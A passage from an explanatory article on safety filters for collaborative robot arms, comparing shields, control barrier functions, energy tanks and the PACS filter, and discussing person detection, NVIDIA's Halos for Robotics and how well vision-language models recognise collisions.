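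Thumm and Althoff tested the shield only in simulation, using a recording of a person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. A policy trained without the shield had dangerous collisions in about 20% of runs, while one trained with it had none. Both reached their goal about 65% of the time. In about 10% of the shielded runs, the recorded person walked into the arm after it had stopped.

#### Allowing gentle contact

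An arm that always stops before contact can't place a screwdriver in a moving hand. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) changes the check to allow contact below an energy limit. When the two spaces overlap, the shield works out whether the arm could trap the body part against a surface or another part of the robot. It can rule this out if, for example, the gap is wider than the body part or the arm is moving away from the surface. The shield then brakes the arm if the arm's kinetic energy exceeds the limit for that type of contact, free or trapped.

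ISO's limit of 280 N for blunt contact with a trapped hand corresponds to about 0.52 joules, the kinetic energy of the earlier 10 kg robot moving at 0.32 m/s. Thumm and colleagues use lower limits for sharp shapes because laboratory tests suggest that ISO's limits don't prevent skin damage when an edge presses on a trapped body part.

To measure how much the shield slows the robot, they recorded six people doing five bench tasks, including driving screws, while the robot stood still. They then replayed the recordings to a simulated arm and measured how much of its usual movement it completed under each method:

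| Method | Share of unrestricted movement |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 7% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59% |
| Limit the energy, treating every contact as trapped | 82% |
| Limit the energy according to the type of contact | 93% |

People in the recordings couldn't react to a moving robot, but a live test beside a real arm gave similar figures of 94% for the full shield and 56% for the last-moment stop. A shield can therefore be much faster than a fixed safety zone and still have a safety proof.

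The team tested the contacts on instruments instead of people. They drove the arm, fitted in turn with four gripper shapes, against a force gauge at the settings for five body regions, and also drove it against a pendulum. No reading exceeded its limit. They entered the position of an imaginary hand manually, so these tests checked energy control but not the detection of people. The proof also assumes people approach at no more than 1.6 m/s, although the usual assumption for distances under half a metre is 2.0 m/s.

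### A barrier around the person

A control barrier function can steer the arm as well as slow it. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, define a safety margin h and limit how fast it may shrink:

**h = d_min − C**
**dh/dt ≥ −γ h**

Here d_min is the smallest distance that the software predicts between the person and the arm if the arm brakes now, C is the minimum distance allowed, and γ sets how abruptly the filter acts. Parma and colleagues set C to 25 cm and γ to 9.65 per second. When d_min exceeds C by 10 cm, that margin may shrink at up to 0.97 m/s. At 1 cm it may shrink at only 0.1 m/s, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The controller searches 500 times a second for the command that stays closest to the planned movement while satisfying the inequality for each relevant pair of points on the person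 and the robot.

They compared three controllers on a scripted pick-and-place route in simulation, using recorded human movements. Each ran for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours:

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed limit, fixed path | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 63% |
| Barrier function, limited deviation and adjustable speed | 789 | 93% |

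The third controller is the most useful, since the second was fast partly because it missed more than a third of its target points. Much of the gain over the conventional limit comes from the sensors. The conventional controller assumed the person was always approaching at 1.6 m/s, while the barrier function used the person's measured movement.

The team also tested the third controller on a real UR10e arm while a camera tracked a person live. When the person moved quickly towards the arm, the margin briefly became negative while the arm was still approaching, because the arm could not reverse fast enough and the person had not moved as the software predicted. Parma and colleagues conclude that their method "mathematically guarantees safety", but this test shows that the guarantee holds only if the prediction is right and the motors are strong enough. Thumm's shield is less exposed to this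 problem because it accounts for the worst movement a person could make within the assumed speed limit, but it has to brake earlier.

Sometimes no command satisfies the inequality. Parma's controller then brakes as hard as it can, and the filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) makes an emergency stop. Either response can leave the robot's arm resting on a person's hand.

#### A barrier function on a learned policy

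Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, applied a barrier function to π0.5, a vision-language-action model. Their software turns depth readings into a map of occupied space and solves Poisson's equation over the open space. The solution is a smooth function that is zero on every surface and positive in open space, so it can serve as the barrier function h. The filter checks points all over the arm and on whatever the gripper holds.

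In 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles but no people, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23% to 91%. Task success also rose, from 49% to 56%, because collisions had been causing many attempts to fail. When the filter ignored the held object, only 77% of runs were free of collisions, which matters for any robot that carries tools.

The improvement was uneven. In the tasks that varied the object to pick up, success fell from 50% to 39%. Some failures occurred because the policy reached for an object that the filter prevented it from touching. Wilkinson and colleagues also reran the filter from *VLSA* (2025), which protects only the gripper. With that filter, the policy completed more tasks (68%), but only 73% of runs were free of collisions.

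In one trial on a real Franka arm, the new filter kept its safety value positive throughout, although a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, and the arm put a banana into a bowl twice. This shows the system can run fast enough on real sensors, but a single trial gives almost no evidence of how often it would fail.

### A cap on the robot's energy

An energy tank is a running total, kept by the control software, of the energy the controller can still put into the arm. An engineer sets the starting amount, and the software subtracts whatever the controller uses. When the total reaches zero, the controller can't add any more energy. Leaving aside the energy needed to hold the arm up, a starting amount of 0.52 joules keeps the 10 kg robot below 0.32 m/s whatever the policy proposes. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) links this kind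 of control to ISO's limits for each body region.

A fixed cap is attractive mainly because it works even if no sensor has detected the person. But the engineer must set it for the worst contact that could happen, so the robot is slow even in an empty room.

Choosing the balance is also hard, because useful work takes energy. Pushing a part 1 cm into a housing with a force of 60 N takes 0.6 joules, so a tank with 0.52 joules would run out before the part was in place. A balance of 10 joules would be plenty, but would also let the arm reach 1.4 m/s. Zanella and colleagues warn that a generously filled tank can satisfy a formal proof of stability while offering little practical protection.

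A robot can also release a permitted amount of energy dangerously fast, so some newer designs limit power, the rate at which energy flows. Zanella and colleagues describe one such design that can't strictly enforce chosen upper limits on power and energy at the same time. This makes the design harder to check against ISO's table.

### Keeping the policy on familiar ground

A safety filter that pushes the arm aside can leave a learned policy in a position that its training never covered. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested PACS, a safety filter meant to avoid this by slowing or stopping the arm without changing its path. The policy receives images and joint angles but not the arm's speed, so its inputs are much the same whether the arm moves slowly or quickly.

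In three simulated tasks with a ball moving across the table, a diffusion policy succeeded 4% of the time with a barrier function and about 70% with PACS. With its usual controller and no filter, the policy succeeded 91% of the time. Most of the drop from 91% to 70% came from converting the policy's commands into joint movements, since the same setup also scored 70% with the braking switched off.

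Römer and colleagues then ran 30 trials of each task on a real Franka arm, with and without PACS:

| Task | Time over the safety limit without PACS | Success without PACS | Success with PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | 67% | 77% | 80% |
| Taking blocks from a person's hand | 32% | 100% | 97% |
| The same handover with a vision-language-action model | 41% | 77% | 80% |
| Putting a fork into the mouth of a printed face | 85% | 63% | 63% |

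With PACS, the robot never exceeded the limit, and its success rate hardly changed. The figures in the first column are less alarming than they look, because the robot counted as over the limit whenever a worst-case movement by the person could have made the contact too hard. The filter uses the same kind of calculation, so its perfect score shows that it worked as designed but doesn't test its assumptions about people. The team also used the robot to feed a real person, but only as a demonstration.

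In the sorting task, the policy succeeded 43% of the time with a barrier function and 80% with PACS. The barrier function often pushed the arm into positions missing from the training data, and the policy had trouble recovering. But PACS can only slow the arm along its path, so if somebody stays in the way, the arm has to wait instead of going round them.

#### Training with the filter switched on

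Another remedy is to train the policy with the filter already in place. In a second simulated experiment by Thumm and Althoff, a person blocked the shortest route to the goal. The policy trained with the filter learned to get around the person, while the one trained without it never did and still collided in about a quarter of runs late in training. Each collision ended the run, so the policy without the filter probably had too few chances to discover what worked.

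That policy learned by trial and error, while most policies in the earlier sections learned from demonstrations. For those policies, someone would have to record demonstrations with the filter running, and Römer and colleagues point out that existing datasets don't include such demonstrations.

Training with a filter may also teach a policy to rely on it. If the only penalty for heading towards a person is a short delay, training does little to discourage the policy from doing so, and the filter has to intervene more often. Developers can penalise those interventions or train the policy to avoid danger without the filter. *ShieldVLA* (2026) takes the second approach, using a learned estimate of which situations are still safe. Across five benchmarks, it cut a measure of unsafe behaviour by 57% on average. A filter would then have to intervene less often, but would still be needed for the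 remaining violations.

### Finding the person

Shields and barrier functions need accurate data on where the person is. If the sensors miss a hand, the shield's proof that the arm is safe will still be valid for the scene they detected, but it won't cover that hand.

Suppose an assembler reaches into the arm's path 60 times an hour and the detector misses one reach in 100,000. The detector then misses an average of 0.0006 reaches an hour, which is 600 times the upper bound for performance level d. The comparison is fair because the detector is part of the safety function.

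The experiments used far better sensing than most workbenches have. Thumm and colleagues tracked people with a motion-capture system, while Wilkinson and colleagues used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. Even so, Wilkinson and colleagues note that their filter can't protect anything the sensors never observe. Their software also removes a box around the target from its obstacle map so that the gripper can touch the target. During a handover, an assembler's fingers would usually be inside that box, so the software would presumably remove them from the map too.

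Touch and proximity sensors could cover some blind spots. The Italian company Generative Bionics is building a humanoid with a sensing skin and separate safety-critical controls, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). The company plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027.

#### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

The chipmaker NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026, a commercial attempt to make AI-based detection reliable enough for safety functions. The system, which NVIDIA describes in *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics*, combines a computer, an operating system and designs for safety applications. A physically separate part of the chip, with its own power and clock, makes the safety decisions, so a crash in the main AI software shouldn't disable that part.

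One of the designs uses cameras mounted around a building. AI software locates people and vehicles, while a second program checks for blocked cameras, failed connections and images unlike those the AI was trained on. If the lights dim, for instance, the system stops relying on the cameras and the robot returns to its onboard safety functions.

In NVIDIA's example, a driverless forklift loads a trailer. Its onboard sensors detect the trailer's walls as obstacles and keep stopping it, so the system switches off the sensors' safety functions while the cameras show nobody in the loading area. If the cameras miss a person, the error is therefore more serious than in a system where they can only slow the forklift down. The testing body TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept for this example, which is a much weaker endorsement than a certificate for a working installation.

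Agility is building NVIDIA's Halos computer and operating system into its own system for detecting people around Digit. Quartz reported in June 2026 that the two companies planned to have NVIDIA's accredited laboratory inspect Digit before seeking final certification from an outside body. The laboratory inspects how well customers have integrated NVIDIA's products. Certification bodies accept its inspections as part of their process, so its certificate is a step towards certifying the robot.

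Neither NVIDIA nor Quartz reports a final certificate for Digit or says how often its system misses a person. NVIDIA cites more than 18,000 engineering years of work on vehicle safety, which measures effort rather than results. Certified hardware would make it less likely that a chip fault keeps the robot from detecting a person, but it wouldn't stop a neural network from overlooking a worker crouching behind a crate.

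### Dangers that force and distance don't reveal

Even with perfect detection, a filter that measures only force, speed or distance can pass a harmful movement:

- A blade can cut at an energy that would be harmless from a padded gripper. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle with a foam ball, which feel very different at the same energy.
- An arm can spill hot coffee over somebody without touching them.
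- A frail person may be hurt by a contact that is within the limits.
- The arm can hand over the wrong object perfectly gently, such as a bottle of solvent instead of a bottle of water.

A filter can deal with some of these if it receives the relevant information. Thumm's shield already has separate limits for sharp shapes, but an engineer has to specify the shape in advance. A robot whose policy can pick up anything on the bench needs some way to recognise that it is holding a knife, and vision-language models are an obvious candidate.

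#### Can vision-language models spot a collision?

In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested whether vision-language models can recognise collisions. They simulated homes shared by a person and a four-legged robot with an arm, and showed three models short clips of three moments each. In one task, the models had to say whether the robot was safe, touching the scene or touching the person. In the other, they had to warn of an imminent collision. Each task had 450 clips, divided equally between the three possible answers.

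The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. The best score on either task was 56 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A human expert scored up to 74 on the same clips, so some of them were hard to judge from three moments. On average, the models recognised 57% of imminent collisions with a person. The same kind of failure appeared in real recordings.

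False alarms would also be a problem. In clips where the robot came within 1.5 m of the person without touching them, the expert wrongly predicted a collision 22% of the time when given all the camera views. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more than three times as often. An assembler at a shared bench is nearly always within 1.5 m of the arm, so a monitor with such frequent false alarms would keep stopping the arm. A map of the scene from above reduced the false alarms but made the models worse at telling whether the robot was already touching something.

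Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test a different ability. According to Wang, Xu and Huang, they cover physical danger broadly but don't include depth images or a robot sharing space with a person. A model may correctly identify boiling water as a burn hazard but fail to detect that the robot's elbow is about to knock over the kettle. Good results on one kind of test don't make up for poor results on the other.

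Newer models may well score higher, but a higher score alone wouldn't make a model a safety function, because nobody can yet calculate how often it will fail dangerously in a particular workplace. The model would also have to respond in time. The clips that preceded contact with a person ended 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before the contact, so a model that takes a second to respond would be too late.

A vision-language model can still help if its output can only tighten the robot's safety limits. For example, it could switch the shield to the limits for sharp objects whenever it classifies the object in the gripper as a blade. If it mistakes a spoon for a knife, the arm slows down unnecessarily. If it misses a knife, the arm is no more dangerous than it would be without the model, provided nobody has relaxed another safeguard in reliance on the model.

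### A filtered robot is harder to read and to correct

A filter can also hide what the robot is about to do. Parma and colleagues warn that an arm that leaves its path to avoid a person can confuse the operator. In the earlier example with two trays, the model of the observer gave the right-hand tray a probability of 68% when the hand was halfway along a straight reach. If a filter had pushed the hand 15 cm to the left by then, the model would give that tray only about 41%, and the assembler would start to expect the wrong one.

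PACS slows the robot along its planned path without changing the path's shape, so the motion should be easier to read than with a barrier function. But a pause can also mislead, because people often wait for an arm to stop before they take an object from it. If a filter halts the arm while it is holding out a screwdriver, the assembler may take that as an offer and pull before the gripper is ready to open. The filter could switch on a light to show that the pause is not an offer. None of these experiments tested whether people could still tell what a filtered robot was going to do.

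Corrections are harder to handle because a distance filter can't distinguish a hand reaching out to push the robot's elbow aside from a hand about to be hit. The arm stops or backs away before the assembler can touch it, and if its controller holds a stopped arm stiffly, pushing won't move it.

Filters that allow contact can still interfere when a person pushes the robot. If an assembler pushes a freely moving arm with 20 N over 10 cm, the push can add 2 joules, nearly four times the 0.52 joules allowed for a trapped hand. That could bring the 10 kg robot to 0.63 m/s and trigger a stop, although the assembler supplied all of the extra energy. Damping can absorb much of that energy but makes the arm harder to push. Zanella and colleagues describe an energy tank that counts the energy from human pushes separately, so the controller can respond to them without breaking its limit.

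It would be better to let the assembler switch the arm to hand guiding before pushing it, for instance with a button on the forearm. The filter could then let the hand come close while keeping a low speed limit and guarding against the arm trapping anything. The network that Lippi and colleagues trained to recognise deliberate pushes could make the switch without a button, but if it mistook an accidental bump for a push, it would turn off the distance limit just as somebody hit the arm. A button avoids this error, though the assembler needs a free hand to press it.
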